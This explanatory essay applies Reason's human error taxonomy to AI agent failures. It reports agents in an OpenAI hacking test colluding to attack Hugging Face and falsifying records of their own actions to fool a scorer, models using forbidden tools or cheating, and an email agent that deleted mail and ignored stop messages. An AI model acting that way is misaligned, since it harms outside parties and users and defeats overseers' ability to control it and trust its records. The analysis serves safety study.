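The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code as proof, but some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join the attack, which gave them access to private data.

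METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the codes, but they believed a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any code obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. Like the operators at Chernobyl, the agents broke rules on purpose and were also mistaken about their situation.

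According to METR, the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found altered entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and all the alterations were small. When agents gave a reason for wanting to alter records, it was always to fool the automated scorer, not people.

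These findings come from three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

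On this evidence the attack was a violation. It was not a slip or a lapse, because the agents knew what they were doing, and it was not sabotage, because harming Hugging Face was not the goal. Many of the agents had no permitted way to pass the test, which suggests the violation was a necessary one.

The fit is poor in one respect, because Reason's rule-breakers generally expect nothing bad to happen, whereas breaking into a company and taking its private data is already a harm. A closer comparison is a student who burgles the school office to read the marking scheme. He has nothing against the school, but few people would say he was cutting a corner. Reason's scheme covers people who expect no harm and people who want it, but not people who foresee harm and accept it to get something else. Google DeepMind's short definition of misalignment covers the student's case more easily, because it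 requires only that the system knowingly caused harm.

### Optimising violation or misalignment?

The trial recruiter and the agents with a broken tool were trying to complete the task they had been given, so "necessary violation" describes them better than "optimising violation". Reason used the latter term for people who serve their own ends instead of the task, and breaking a rule to raise a score does not by itself meet that definition.

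The case of o3 is harder to classify, because it could have tried to write a program that really was fast. If o3 valued the score for its own sake, as the driver enjoys speed for its own sake, the violation was optimising. However, METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests, and regards the cheating as something they learned in training. A learned habit of taking the shortcut is more like a routine violation.

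These distinctions are useful mainly because they suggest different remedies. Someone who breaks a rule to reach an impossible target may stop when the target changes. A developer can set targets that honest work can meet, and not penalize agents for reporting that a task is impossible. Removing the impossible tasks from OpenAI's test would have removed the reason many of the agents had to look for a way to cheat. A saboteur would still want to do harm, so the developer would have to restrict what the system can do and monitor it. The word "misalignment" covers both cases, so a developer can't tell from it which problem to work on.

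METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring system and fixing those instead of punishing the model. That advice makes sense for a system that takes whatever shortcut is available, but it would do little about one whose goal was to cause damage.

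Two objections to the milder label remain. The first is that a violation presupposes a rule that the violator in some sense accepts. A driver who speeds usually agrees that there should be speed limits, so appealing to his conscience might work. A model's statement that a tool is forbidden shows only that the model has information about the rule, not that it accepts the rule. Training rewards whatever scores well, and the rule may never have influenced the model's choice.

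The results under pressure suggest that this is too sweeping. In Sehwag and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o declined to continue at about half of the pressure levels, apparently because it could see no safe way to finish. It used the forbidden tool in 46 per cent of scenarios, on average at about the sixth message, so the rule seems to have restrained it for a while. Whether or not GPT-4o accepted the rule as a person would, its behaviour resembles that of someone who gives in to pressure.

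The other objection is that a mild label could hide a dangerous disposition. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot. A reader commented that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task. Both could be right, because an agent whose only goal is to pass a test is still unsafe if it will attack an outside company to do so.

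METR argues that where cheating earns a higher score, training may favour a model that cheats over one that respects the user's wishes. It may even favour a model that cheats to keep its developers from training away some other goal. This is an argument about a possible risk, not an experimental finding, but it means developers can't treat small violations as harmless just because each one does little damage.

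Both labels can apply to the same case, because "violation" describes an act and "misalignment" usually describes the system that performed it. The example of the student in the school office suggests an addition to Reason's scheme. Investigators could record whether an agent foresaw harm to somebody and went ahead, as well as why it broke the rule. The trial recruiter's invented excuse makes this hard to judge, but in the Hugging Face case the agents' own reasoning makes it fairly clear.

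## Can an investigator tell which type of failure occurred?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left a long record of their reasoning, and METR's investigators spent days reading it. Most failures leave much less evidence. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an AI agent had started deleting her email after she told it to wait for her approval. The public evidence is mainly her own posts and a screenshot.

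### The deleted inbox

Yue was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his blog. She asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting messages anyway, and she could not stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer. Several things went wrong, and they may not all be the same type of failure.

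The first was the loss of the instruction. Yue says that the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. If she is right, this was a lapse at the storage stage, at least for the agent as a whole. But her account is the only evidence for that explanation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) repeats it with the word "reportedly" and lists only one news article, about her account. To confirm the explanation, an investigator would need the summary that replaced the earlier conversation.

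The screenshot of the deletions also shows the agent's commands and the comments it wrote beside them. One comment describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. The agent then kept issuing commands of this kind, so the deletions look more like a bad plan carried out as written than a slip. If the summary had dropped Yue's instruction, that lapse led to a mistake, in which the agent treated its job as clearing the inbox instead of suggesting what to clear. Even without the instruction, an assistant should ask before deleting mail in bulk, and the word "nuclear" suggests that the model had registered the step as drastic, so the mistake would be a failure to apply a good rule. If the summary did preserve the instruction, the same commands could be a violation, or the agent could have misread something as permission.

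The ignored stop messages are the hardest part to classify. According to the screenshot, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, and told it to stop at 6:02 and again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. The earlier compaction cannot have removed messages that she had not yet sent. Perhaps the software held her messages back until the current task ended, in which case the model made no error at this stage because it had not yet received them. Perhaps the model received them but continued its routine without taking them into account, which would resemble a strong habit intrusion. If it did take them into account and still continued, that would be a violation. The screenshot shows when the messages appeared in the chat, but not when they entered the context window.

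### The model or the software

Even if Yue is right about compaction, the lapse may not have been the model's. The software determines when to compact a session, which text to protect and what prompt the model gets for writing the summary. If the software cut off the oldest text, no model could have kept the instruction. If the software prompted the model to keep all lasting constraints and the model left this one out, the omission was the model's.

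An investigator with the session log could separate these causes by asking several models to summarise the same history with the same prompt, then asking one model to summarise it with several prompts. Chen ran a test of this kind, giving some models summaries that other models had written.

Wang and colleagues imitated this incident in an experiment. Nearly all the deletions happened in sessions where the summary had omitted the instruction, so a deletion was strong evidence that the instruction was missing. Yue's agent may have used a different model and compaction method, so the result makes her explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

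### What a model's own account is worth

Suppose a user in Yue's position asks the agent whether it remembers being told to wait, and the agent apologises and says that it remembered the instruction and broke it. The agent could make this apparent confession to a violation whether or not it had the instruction when it deleted the email, because the user's question put the instruction back into the context window.

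When someone asks a model to explain an earlier action, it produces new text that fits the transcript but may not describe the computation behind the action. Sycophancy could also shape the answer, since an angry user may prefer an apology to a theory about delayed messages. People's explanations can be unreliable too, as with the doctor who cannot remember whether she forgot the kidney rule or never considered it.

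One way to check an agent's explanation of its action would be to give the transcript to a second model that had no part in the events and ask it why the agent acted as it did. If the second model gives the same explanation, the agent's account may contain nothing beyond what any reader could infer. Text the agent wrote before it acted, such as the "nuclear option" comment, is better evidence because it was in the context window and could have influenced the action.

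### Tests that could separate the types

An investigator can put an AI agent back in the situation that led to its error, which nobody could do with the Welsh bus driver. The investigator restores the session to a point just before the error, changes one thing and runs it again. This works if somebody has kept the session log, the software settings and access to the same version of the model.

The table gives the results that each type of failure should produce. The entries are inferences from Reason's definitions, not experimental findings.

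| Test | Lapse | Rule-based mistake | Knowledge-based mistake | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly for the rule or fact | Correct answer if the text is still there or in the weights; none if compaction removed it | States the rule but may say it doesn't apply | Wrong answer or none | Correct answer |
| Add a reminder just before the action | Most failures stop | Little change, unless the reminder says that the rule applies here | Little change, unless the reminder supplies the missing knowledge | Little change |
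| Make the task longer or busier | More failures | Little change | Little change | Little change, unless honest work gets harder |
| Increase the reward for breaking the rule | Little change | Little change | Little change | More failures |
| Repeat the run many times | Failures in some runs | Much the same error in most runs | Failures in most runs, perhaps with varying guesses | Failures in some or most runs, often with similar excuses |

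Slips should respond to workload as lapses do, but a written plan that the next action contradicts would point to a slip.

Researchers have used several of these tests separately. TriggerBench's matched questions are a version of the first, and PropensityBench's pressure messages are a version of the fourth. None of the studies described so far ran all five tests on the same set of failures, so it is unknown how often the results would agree.

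A blog post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, proposes a similar procedure. The investigator would first put the relevant safety information back into the context just before the decision. If the model then behaves well, the information had lost its influence over a long session. If the failure persists, the investigator would give the model a way to request more information before taking a risky step. Failures that persist after both changes would suggest a fault in the model's values. The post predicts that these two changes would resolve most cases but reports no experiment.

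The second step covers a case missing from the table, in which the agent never had the crucial fact but could have learned it by asking the user one question. Reason might call this a knowledge-based mistake, but the agent's error was failing to notice that it should ask, and a developer would have to train or prompt it to do so.

The tests in the table are also imperfect, because a message can affect an agent in more than one way. A reminder brings a rule back to the agent's attention, but it also signals that somebody cares about the rule, so an agent that was knowingly breaking it might start to comply. A message about money or deadlines adds an incentive, but it also distracts the agent and might cause lapses. Investigators could allow for this by running comparison sessions with messages of the same length that remind the agent of an unrelated rule, or that describe the deadline without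 giving any reason to cheat.

In 13 sessions, Wang and colleagues' agent deleted email even though they had restated the instruction after compaction. An investigator would learn more by copying each session just before the deletion and asking the model whether the user had authorised it than by adding another reminder. If the model answers yes, it probably made a mistake by misreading "continue" as permission. If it answers no, the failure could be a slip, a lapse or a violation, and the workload and incentive tests could help to distinguish them.

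Yue had unintentionally run a rough workload test, since the same request worked on the small inbox and failed on the large one. But the inboxes must also have differed in content. Even careful reruns show only what the system tends to do in that situation. If a lost instruction causes the failure in nine out of ten reruns, it probably caused the original failure too, but something else could have.

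### Splitting error into bias and variance

Repeating a run can also provide a measure that doesn't mention forgetting or intention at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, borrow a standard idea from statistics and split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one. Variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. They then define

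error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

where the totals run over a set of questions. At 0, the model makes the same errors every time. At 1, its errors are entirely inconsistent.

Suppose three models are each asked ten times which of four painkillers a patient on warfarin should take, and the correct answer is paracetamol. Each answer counts as 1 for the chosen drug and 0 for the others, and the error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a different formula based on probabilities, but they report similar results with this one.

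| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ibuprofen | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 4 paracetamol, 6 ibuprofen | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.4 |
| 4 paracetamol, 2 ibuprofen, 2 aspirin, 2 naproxen | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.6 |

The second and third models are right equally often, but the third model's wrong answers are spread across three drugs, so more of its error is variance.

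Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When they split the runs on each question at the median length, the longer runs were also more incoherent, although about as accurate.

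Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They think this makes research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

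### What the critics say

RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A nearly perfect model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that the paper gives too much weight to the cases where larger models did worse. For Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions.

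A reply from the paper's team accepts some of this criticism. It agrees that "coherence" was a confusing term for the consistency of errors across samples, which is what the paper measured, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The current version uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

Another post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the finding about length. For many questions, a short plausible argument may lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can lead to any of them. If so, longer runs would vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model answered them.

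RobertM's most important objection for classifying failures is that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a bad aim. A model that always recommends ibuprofen because it never learned about the warfarin interaction is making a knowledge-based mistake, while one that always recommends it to cause bleeding is committing sabotage, but both get the same score.

### Does the measure avoid assumptions about intention?

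In one sense, an investigator can tell which type of failure occurred. Reason's second question, whether the actions went as planned, requires a plan, but Hägele and colleagues need only a correct answer and repeated runs. Somebody still has to choose the correct answer, so they measure failure against what the tester wanted, much as Google DeepMind measures it against what the developer wanted. Choosing the correct answer is easy for an exam question but harder for a request to tidy an inbox.

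The measure also doesn't sort failures the way Reason's types do. In Jo's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the plain car wash question wrong every time, so its error was probably almost all bias, even though the model had the knowledge it needed. An agent that breaks a rule on purpose in half its runs has a lot of variance. It would therefore be wrong to treat variance as the accidental part of a model's behaviour and bias as the misaligned part.

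With a yes-or-no outcome on a single task, the measure adds nothing to the failure rate. If an agent wrongly deletes email in a proportion p of runs, and we score each deletion as 1, then

error = p, bias² = p², variance = p(1 − p)

and error-incoherence is 1 − p, which is just the success rate. Wang and colleagues' agent, with deletions in 30 per cent of sessions, would score 0.7.

Some of that variance also came from the summary, since deletions were much more common when it lacked the instruction. The outcome looks like chance from the start of the session, but just after compaction, much of it depends on what the summary contains. An investigator can therefore restart the session from several points to find the step after which failure becomes much more likely.

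The split between bias and variance is more useful for choosing a remedy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of runs, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while bias stayed the same. Averaging would therefore help the model whose answers are scattered across three drugs, but not the one whose answer is always ibuprofen. The researchers note that averaging is impractical for many real-world actions, because an agent often cannot undo them.

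### How well human raters agree

Tests and reruns take time, so people often classify a failure just by reading a report. In his review of spreadsheet errors, Panko argues that a taxonomy has failed if different people cannot apply it in the same way. He says the usual goal is 90 per cent agreement, though 70 per cent may be enough for an exploratory study.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is the best-known accident analysis scheme based on Reason's work. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for aviation. It has 19 categories on four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision, and the organisation. Its "skill-based errors" correspond roughly to slips and lapses, and its "decision errors" to mistakes.

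Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 people with similar training to classify 95 causes taken from real accident reports. Overall agreement was acceptable, but five of the 19 categories fell below the minimum standard: skill-based errors, decision errors, inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations and supervisory violations. These categories also fell short when Ergai compared people's classifications with their own earlier ones.

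Among unsafe acts, the raters therefore had most trouble telling a good plan badly executed from a bad plan. Neither of the two HFACS categories for violations by the person doing the work was among the five. This fits the surveys of drivers, in which violations were more clearly distinct from errors than one kind of error was from another. In a journal article on the same study, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) conclude that HFACS is reliable, though they note that the training could be improved. The raters had an easier task than real investigators, because somebody had already picked out each cause.

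Researchers still disagree about the wider evidence. *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement between raters, with better results after more training. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied in a letter that the review had misrepresented three of these papers. By his count, five of the six papers that specifically tested agreement between raters found HFACS unreliable.

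Part of the dispute is about what counts as agreement. The US military's version adds nearly 150 detailed codes, and Burnham says raters agreed mainly on rejecting codes that obviously didn't apply. If two investigators each choose a different code out of 150, they still agree that the other 148 don't apply, which is 99 per cent agreement even though they disagree completely about which code does. Shappell answered, in a response printed with the letter, that the detailed codes are not part of HFACS and that their failure doesn't discredit the 19 main categories. He has an obvious interest in the scheme, but the distinction is fair.

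Smaller studies with well-trained raters have had moderate success. Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues, in *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, had three analysts classify problems in heart operations and measured their agreement with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The analysts' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.635 in one study and 0.642 in another. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

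Schemes for AI agents have less evidence of this sort. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that judges each action before an agent takes it. Their scheme has ten categories of fault, including omitting a required check, failing to apply a rule, and using a wrong record of what has happened so far. These could describe different parts of the Yue case, and none requires judging whether the agent broke a rule on purpose. The scheme also allows "unknown" when the record doesn't support any category, which would suit the ignored stop messages.

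An OpenAI model proposed the labels and a second model accepted, revised or rejected them. Gu and colleagues then compared the labels for when harm occurred with existing judgements of which sessions were unsafe, and the two agreed closely. This supports the labels for timing, but not those for which fault occurred. Two models can share a misunderstanding, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

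### Labels and hindsight

Some safety researchers think better agreement would not solve the main problem. Erik Hollnagel, Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Nancy Leveson have argued, in different ways, that "human error" is a judgement people make after they know the outcome, and that it can end an inquiry before anyone examines the system in which the person worked. Once we know that the agent emptied the inbox, it seems obvious that it should have asked first. Calling the failure a lapse draws attention away from the software's design, including why compaction could remove a standing instruction and why the owner could not stop the agent from her phone.

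Hollnagel's alternative starts with what an observer can see. Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, explains that Hollnagel classifies actions by how they depart from a plan, such as omitting a step, repeating one, or doing something too early. Deleting mail before Yue approved it would be a jump forward, an action that should have come later. Investigators could agree on that without knowing whether the instruction was still in the context window. They would still have to choose a plan for comparison, in this case Yue's.

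Bolton calls the distinctions between Reason's kinds of slip "fuzzy" but still considers them useful. He says Hollnagel's categories have served mainly to detect errors, while Reason's have helped designers to understand why errors occur and to change the system accordingly. The jump forward, for example, would look the same whether the agent had lost the instruction or defied it, but each cause would need a different repair.

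Reason's later model of accidents, often called the Swiss cheese model, partly resolves the objection. In this model, an unsafe act is the last in a series of failures that can begin with decisions by managers and designers. Three of the four levels in HFACS cover factors that contribute to the unsafe act. On this view, an investigator who identifies a lapse should also ask what made it likely and why nothing caught it.

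That reply depends on investigators going on to ask. If they rely on the tests in the table, they could stop too early, because each test changes what the model receives and leaves the software around it unchanged. Investigators of Yue's case should vary the software too. They could put her instruction in the system message, which compaction left intact in Chen's experiment, or deliver her stop messages to the model before its next command. If the same model then waits for approval and stops when she tells it to, the most useful finding would be about the software, even if "lapse" is still the right name for what happened.

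## Do reminders and checklists prevent AI lapses as they prevent human ones?

A reminder just before an action helps an investigator recognise a lapse, and if it prevents the failure, it also fixes the problem. Airlines and hospitals use reminders, checklists and rules against interrupting people at critical moments, and there are rough equivalents for AI agents. Reminders also work well for agents if they name the rule that applies. Checklists help less consistently, partly because an agent can read an accurate list and still act against it.

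### Why trained people leave out steps

On 16 August 1987, the crew of a Northwest Airlines jet took off from Detroit without extending the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. The jet crashed within seconds, killing 156 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crew had not used the taxi checklist, which included the flaps. A controller had given them a runway they did not expect, and they had missed a turn on the way to it. An alarm that should have warned them had no electrical power.

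Key Dismukes, a psychologist at NASA, studied lapses like this with his colleagues. In one set of 75 reports from pilots about memory failures, 74 involved forgetting to do something and one involved forgetting a piece of information. An experienced pilot rarely has to try to remember to set the flaps, because the previous step acts as a prompt. The prompt disappears when somebody interrupts the sequence, a step has to wait, or the pilot has to switch back and forth between tasks.

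The same analysis suggests that an AI agent is most likely to lapse when it resumes a task after doing something else and nothing in the new request reminds it of the rule.

### Reminders that name the rule

In a 2002 paper, *Combating Omission Errors Through Task Analysis and Good Reminders*, Reason describes the kinds of steps people tend to omit. One is a step that comes after the main goal is achieved, such as taking the last page of the original out of a photocopier. He argues that a good reminder catches the person's attention at the critical time, sits close to the step it concerns, and specifies what to do, when and where.

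*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to a direct test of whether reminders prevent lapses in AI agents. In each of 103 scenarios, a user gives an agent a task with a safety rule, such as deleting no email without approval. The two then talk about other things for 56 to 160 turns before the user asks the agent to resume the task. In one version the user repeats the rule when making that request, and in the other the rule appears only in the earlier conversation. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

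| Model | Rule not repeated | Rule repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 9.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 | 17.5 |

Repeating the rule prevented most of the failures in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model that often could not complete the tasks. The histories were only about 6,000 tokens long, so they fit within the agents' context windows.

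Most of these failures were more likely lapses, in which the agents forgot the rule, than mistakes about its scope, in which they assumed it covered only the original request. When the history was short, GPT-5.5 broke the rule in only 1.0 per cent of runs even though the user did not repeat it, so it seems to have understood that the rule still applied. A mistake about scope remains possible because a long gap might make an old rule look out of date.

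The effect of a reminder depended heavily on what it contained. When Shen and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B a reminder that left it to find the relevant rule in the conversation, the rate of unsafe completions fell only from 31.1 to 28.0 per cent, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Using a keyword search to retrieve passages from the conversation lowered the rate to 16.5 per cent. The best of these methods lowered it to 4.3 per cent by using a language model to store each rule with a note of when it applied, and putting the rule back into the prompt when a matching task came up.

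These results agree with Reason's advice, since "remember your instructions" doesn't specify what to do or when. They may also help explain why the closing reminder in Mittal's experiment, which told models to remember all the formatting instructions, had such a small effect by itself. But somebody or something has to identify the relevant rule, and in the best method software had to do this because the agent had failed to remember it.

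Developers of coding agents have reached similar conclusions in practice. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent called OpenDev. Standing instructions, such as one to run tests after every edit, lose their effect in long sessions, so OpenDev adds a short, single-purpose reminder just before the agent would otherwise go wrong. Its developers found that agents complied noticeably more often when the reminder appeared as a user message instead of a system message, but they do not give rates.

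A reminder's effect can also wear off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had three older open-weight models play customers with a fixed goal, such as changing a flight, and restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. They measured how far each model's word probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, their standard for keeping to the goal. Reminders reduced the difference by up to 30 per cent in one model, but in some cases it grew again afterwards. Because the study measured resemblance to GPT-4.1, it is only indirect evidence about forgotten goals.

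How often to repeat a rule is less clear. Gamage proposes repeating prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. The intervals are based on when fewer than half of a model's reports followed the ban on bullet points. None of the experiment's three conditions included repeated reminders, so Gamage inferred the schedule from the decline in compliance. Reminders on this schedule would also come too late for important rules, because Mistral Large 3 was already breaking the ban fairly often at turn 5.

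### How much risk a reminder leaves

Engineers in the nuclear industry have tried to put numbers on omission. As Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, recount, Alan Swain separated errors of omission, where a person fails to do something required, from errors of commission, where a person does something wrong or unnecessary. In 1983 Swain and Henry Guttmann published a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that sets out a method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. It estimates the chance that a worker will omit any one item of a written procedure:

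| How the worker uses the procedure | Ten items or fewer | More than ten items |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks off each item | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Follows it without ticking items off | 0.3% | 1% |
| Does not use it | 5% | 5% |

The figures are based partly on expert judgement, so they are rough estimates. They imply that using the procedure matters more than ticking off its items, although ticking still cuts omissions by about two-thirds.

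GPT-5.5's rates of 12.4 and 1.0 per cent measure something different from the similar figures in the lower rows of the table. THERP covers every item in ordinary plant work, while Shen and colleagues wrote scenarios to make one rule easy to overlook. In both cases, though, a good prompt removes most omissions but not all of them.

Even a small remaining rate matters for an agent that works all day. If an agent has the same chance p of breaking a rule at each opportunity, independently of the others, then

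chance of at least one violation in n opportunities = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 12.4 per cent, the chance reaches 73 per cent after ten opportunities. With p at 1 per cent, it is about 10 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after a hundred. Shen and colleagues prove that, even if the opportunities are not independent, an agent that keeps working will eventually break the rule as long as the risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, however small. In practice the risk might fall, for example because the user corrects the agent. But for an irreversible action, such as permanently deleting an archive, the calculation is a good reason not to rely on reminders alone.

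### Checklists for surgeons and pilots

A checklist is a set of reminders in a fixed order, and the best-known evidence that checklists work comes from surgery. In the 2009 paper *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Staff use it to confirm, for example, the patient's identity and the site of the operation before the first cut. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and complications from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

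Surgical checklists showed almost none of their earlier benefit when the Canadian province of Ontario introduced them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) reported that across 101 hospitals, deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be chance, and complications fell from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

Neither study assigned hospitals at random, so other changes at the eight hospitals may account for some of the improvement that Haynes and colleagues saw. Ontario's hospitals also started with lower rates, which left less room to improve. The physician Lucian Leape suggested in an editorial that many Ontario teams had not actually used the checklist, even though their hospitals reported that they had. In his view, the benefit depends on the team stopping to talk, which a government order cannot guarantee.

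Pilots do not always use checklists correctly either. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, published in 2010, Dismukes and Ben Berman observed 60 airline flights and recorded 194 deviations from proper checklist use. Sometimes the checklist prompted a pilot at the right time, but the pilot gave the correct response out of habit, without looking at the control the item referred to.

### Agents that read the list and ignore it

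Something similar happens with AI agents. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents a plan for a project, such as buying equipment, and had a simulated user request the steps over 44 turns. The user asked for some steps too early, cancelled one, and mentioned some finished steps again. An agent succeeded only if it carried out every permitted step the user requested, repeated a step only when the user explicitly asked, and did nothing else.

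The table shows how often Qwen3-235B succeeded with three kinds of help. The checklist was always accurate and appeared with every message. For the direct instruction, separate software identified which step the user meant and added one line of guidance, such as a note that the step was already complete.

| Qwen3-235B | Conversation only | Checklist | Direct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, no reasoning | 38% | 55% | 84% |
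| 10 steps, with reasoning | 80% | 80% | 88% |
| 15 steps, no reasoning | 50% | 59% | 87% |
| 15 steps, with reasoning | 63% | 88% | 95% |

The checklist clearly helped in two of the four cases. Telling the model what the list implied helped much more when the model did not reason before answering.

The most common error was repeating a finished step. In one episode, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned it again with a new order number. The agent replied that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", and booked it again. It had not forgotten that the step was complete, so a reminder could not help. It seems to have taken the new order number for a new order, which is a mistake about what the user wanted. The user's instructions said that each step should happen only once, so the agent also failed to apply a good rule.

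Agents did better with a list they kept themselves. When Qwen3-235B, without reasoning, updated its own record of each step, it succeeded in 70 per cent of the shorter projects and 79 per cent of the longer ones. Both rates were higher than with the accurate checklist, even though nobody verified what the agent wrote. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state of a task influences a model's behaviour more than reading it does. THERP includes a similar assumption about people, that they omit fewer steps if they tick them off. The model still repeated 21 to 27 finished steps in each set of 128 projects.

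These projects tested whether an agent could avoid doing too much at least as often as they tested whether it remembered to act. PM-Bench, the simulated week of deferred tasks, is closer to the example of the pilot and the flaps. Showing Qwen3.6-35B a record of its outstanding tasks raised its PM-Bench score from 0.63 to 0.72, and direct instructions did no better. Checklists therefore seem more useful against forgotten tasks than against misread requests.

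### To-do lists and stopping early

Many coding agents keep a to-do list as they work. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 500 real software problems, with and without this feature.

| Model | Solved without list | Solved with list | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | about 4 times as high |
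| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | up 36% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | down 30% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | down 32% |

The smallest model gained most because fewer of its runs ended before it had edited any file, 28 per cent with a list compared with 69 per cent without one. A list should prevent this kind of omission, although it may have helped the model organise its search as well as remember what came next.

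The two strongest models spent less mainly because they checked less after making a change. Their success rates barely changed, so much of this checking was probably redundant. But Reason expects people to omit steps like a final check, because they come after the main goal seems complete. A list that ends with the code change could encourage an agent to skip the check. A developer who wants a final test should include it in the list.

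A smaller experiment also found mixed effects. *CP-Agent* (2025) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 forty logic and scheduling problems, three times with a to-do list and three times without. The list helped with three hard problems that the agent had been failing, but in other cases updating it seemed to distract the agent from solving the problem.

### Fewer interruptions

Another defence is to protect people from things that make them forget, such as interruptions. Westbrook and colleagues watched 98 nurses give 4,271 doses at two Sydney hospitals for *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors* (2010). Each interruption was associated with a 12 per cent increase in skipped or faulty procedures and a 13 per cent increase in clinical errors such as a wrong dose. The study was observational, so busier or more complicated rounds might have caused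 some of the interruptions and some of the errors. In aviation, the US sterile cockpit rule of 1981 bans non-essential conversation and tasks during taxiing, take-off and landing, and in most other flight below 10,000 feet.

For an AI agent, unrelated text in the context window is the closest equivalent to an interruption. GPT-5.5 rarely broke the unrepeated rule until a long detour separated the rule from the task. Gamage also gave agents descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools that the task did not need, about 10,000 tokens in all. With this extra text, the share of Mistral Large 3's reports that followed the ban on bullet points at turn 5 fell from 73 to 50 per cent.

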